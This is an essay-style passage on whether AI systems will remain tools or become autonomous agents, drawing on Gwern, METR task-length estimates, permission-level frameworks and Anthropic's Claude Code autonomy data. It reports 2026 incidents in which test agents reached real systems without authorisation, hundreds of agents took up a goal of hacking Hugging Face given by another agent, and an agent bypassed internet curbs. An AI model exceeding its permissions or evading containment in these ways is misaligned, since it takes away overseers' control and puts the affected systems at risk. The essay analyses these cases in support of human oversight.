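Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the hospital laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that kills a strain of bacteria, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 micrograms. If the software learns from doses picked at random, it needs roughly 2,000 results to find the answer to within a microgram. If it picks the doses itself, it can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. If each test gives a clear result, ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024.

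AlphaGo is one of his real examples. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it to positions that were not in the human games it had trained on.

He also offers a proof. An agent can choose to only report its conclusions, so it can do anything a tool can do, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is also about the best possible systems, while a company has to compare the ones it can build and count any damage an agent does while it learns.

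The argument about learning is a good reason to let software choose what to study, but not to leave it unsupervised. If the program proposed each dose and the chemist ran the test, ten tests would still be enough. AlphaGo played its games against itself inside a computer. The argument is more convincing for skills that nobody can simulate well, such as running a business, because software may have to act in the world to learn them.

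### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if a company builds a system that only makes predictions, someone else can turn it into an agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) explains that they can do this by asking the model what a capable agent would do and then doing it. A model that can predict a grandmaster's moves can therefore play chess. A critic of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves.

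The same method works for goals in the physical world. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, wrote in 2023 that a network that answers questions can direct actions if each question includes a goal and the latest sensor readings. Ordinary software picks the action with the highest value of

P(goal achieved | readings, action)

Suppose the goal is to keep a bacterial culture alive overnight. The predictor gives a 70% chance of success if the incubator gets warmer, 55% if nothing changes and 40% if it gets cooler. The software turns up the heat, takes new readings a minute later and runs the predictor again. After twelve hours it has made 720 decisions that nobody approved, and the predictor has not changed.

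The combined system pursues a goal, even though the predictor hasn't acquired one. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover such systems, and a careless developer could leave out their guardrail. In 2023 Bengio called this mainly a political and legal problem, because people could gain a military or commercial advantage by ignoring the guidelines.

Agents made this way have weaknesses. They may act as if a less competent agent will choose their later moves. For example, a model trained on average players' games might avoid a brilliant sacrifice because those players usually lost after trying it. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, developers can often fix this by training the model further on data from its own simulated agents. LawZero's rules forbid training the Predictor on the results of its own answers, so an agent built from it might keep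 some of these weaknesses.

An honest tool could also recommend that people give it more power. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a capable AI for the most efficient plan, the AI itself is one of the best resources available. If the laboratory asks for the cheapest way to test 2,000 molecules, the correct answer may be to let the software order the tests. The software can give this answer without wanting power. The laboratory could also ask for the cheapest plan in which the chemist still approves the tests, and then decide whether her approval is worth the extra cost.

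### Permission as a separate decision

Gwern's arguments are about what people will want to do, so they are compatible with people having a choice. Feng and colleagues use five levels of autonomy to argue that developers can deliberately set how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capability. They suggest that an outside body could certify for other developers how autonomously an agent behaves.

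*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by ExxonMobil staff, describes how a company can limit a system's autonomy as its capability grows. It rates each system from 1 to 5 on what it can do, and again on what the company allows it to do. The capability rating sets an upper limit on permission, and the company then lowers the permission level until the risk is acceptable.

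They apply this to two systems the company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue that goal alone (level 4), but a person supervises it and approves important actions (level 3), because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (level 3), but it only gives advice (level 2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

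These examples show that a company can use a system below its full capability and may have good commercial reasons to do so, but not that the gap will last. Zheng and colleagues designed the advisory system so that parts of its work can move up to level 3 as automatic checks improve. They report no comparison of accidents or costs at different levels.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They would allow semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, and would apply the same rule to AGI if anyone builds it. To illustrate why human control matters, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered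 the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

Their definition depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", since many programming agents already write and run code. An agent that does so inside a sealed test environment is within the limit unless it finds a way out. The limit therefore works only if the constraints actually contain the agent.

### What agents can do and what people let them do

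The best-known measurements of AI agents are of their capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks were too short to measure such models reliably.

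METR lets a model work without interruption to find out whether it can finish a task. A bank could deny the same model access to its accounts without changing the model's score. METR also measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, so a model that finishes a 16-hour task has not necessarily run unsupervised for 16 hours.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how much autonomy people allow Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The increase was steady across model releases, which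 suggests that people were letting the models do more of what they could already do.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This supports Gwern's forecast that people would want agents, but it doesn't show how much those agents may do without approval. ExxonMobil's advisory system and a system that pays suppliers unsupervised could both count as agents.

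### When agents exceed their permission

In 2026, agents being tested reached real systems without authorisation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July in which hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face. Another AI agent, not a person, had given them that goal.

These incidents are evidence against relying on permission alone. A company can rate an agent at level 2, but if the agent can get past the barriers around it, its real autonomy is higher. Holding autonomy constant could therefore require stronger barriers with each new model. But these agents already had tools and could act over many steps, so the incidents don't show that a model that only answers questions would do the same.

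### The restraints of 2026

OpenAI's response shows that a company can restrict what a model does without making it less capable. In September 2026 OpenAI paused tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Giving up a planned release is costly, so it is better evidence of restraint than a promise.

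Other restrictions have less to do with autonomy. OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This controls who can use those capabilities, but a tester could still let an agent use them unsupervised. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force, and sets no general limit on autonomy.

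By 7 October, no one had reported that OpenAI had lifted its pause, which it said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Mathematicians can study and check these results without public access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

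These restraints show that autonomy and capability can be separated for weeks, at least by a company alarmed by its own tests. They don't show that the separation would last under the competitive pressure that Gwern described. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

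### Telling a lasting limit from a delay

A large gap between capability and permission can exist even if permission is only delayed. Suppose the longest task agents can do starts at 16 hours and doubles in length every four months. Under a delay, people let agents do alone whatever agents could do a year earlier. Under a lasting limit, people never allow more than two hours of work without approval.

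| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task agents can do | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Allowed alone, with a one-year delay | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Allowed alone, with a lasting limit | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The two policies look the same today. Under the delay, agents are always allowed to do an eighth of what they can do, so someone who looked only at the gap might think the restriction was holding. To tell the policies apart, we have to check whether the permitted amount grows. The figures from Claude Code suggest that it is growing in programming, although they come from one product and the increase in uninterrupted work comes from its longest sessions.

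Forecasters can also ask why permission would stay low. To test whether AI will remain a tool by default, a comment in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* proposes checking, after five more years, whether the most advanced systems still can't take long series of actions without people, for reasons other than an agreement to slow down. METR's results make that outcome look unlikely because models can already do long tasks, so if autonomy stays low, it will probably be because people restrict it.

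A limit on autonomy would be more likely to last if it applied to every competitor, if companies that kept human approval did not lose customers to those that removed it, and if barriers that stopped this year's agents also stopped next year's. It would look more like a delay if companies relaxed approval requirements whenever an agent performed well for a few months, or abandoned a pause when a competitor released a better product.

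If the limit only delays autonomy, autonomy could jump when the limit ends. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that capable tools would speed up agents when they arrive. In the example above, a company that lifted a two-hour limit after two years could let its agents attempt tasks 512 times as long the next day. The post considers whether researchers should therefore develop agents sooner, while the tools are still weak. But this assumes that agents will come anyway, and it gives up time to test barriers. A company could avoid the jump by raising the limit in small steps and going back a step if agents exceeded their permissions.
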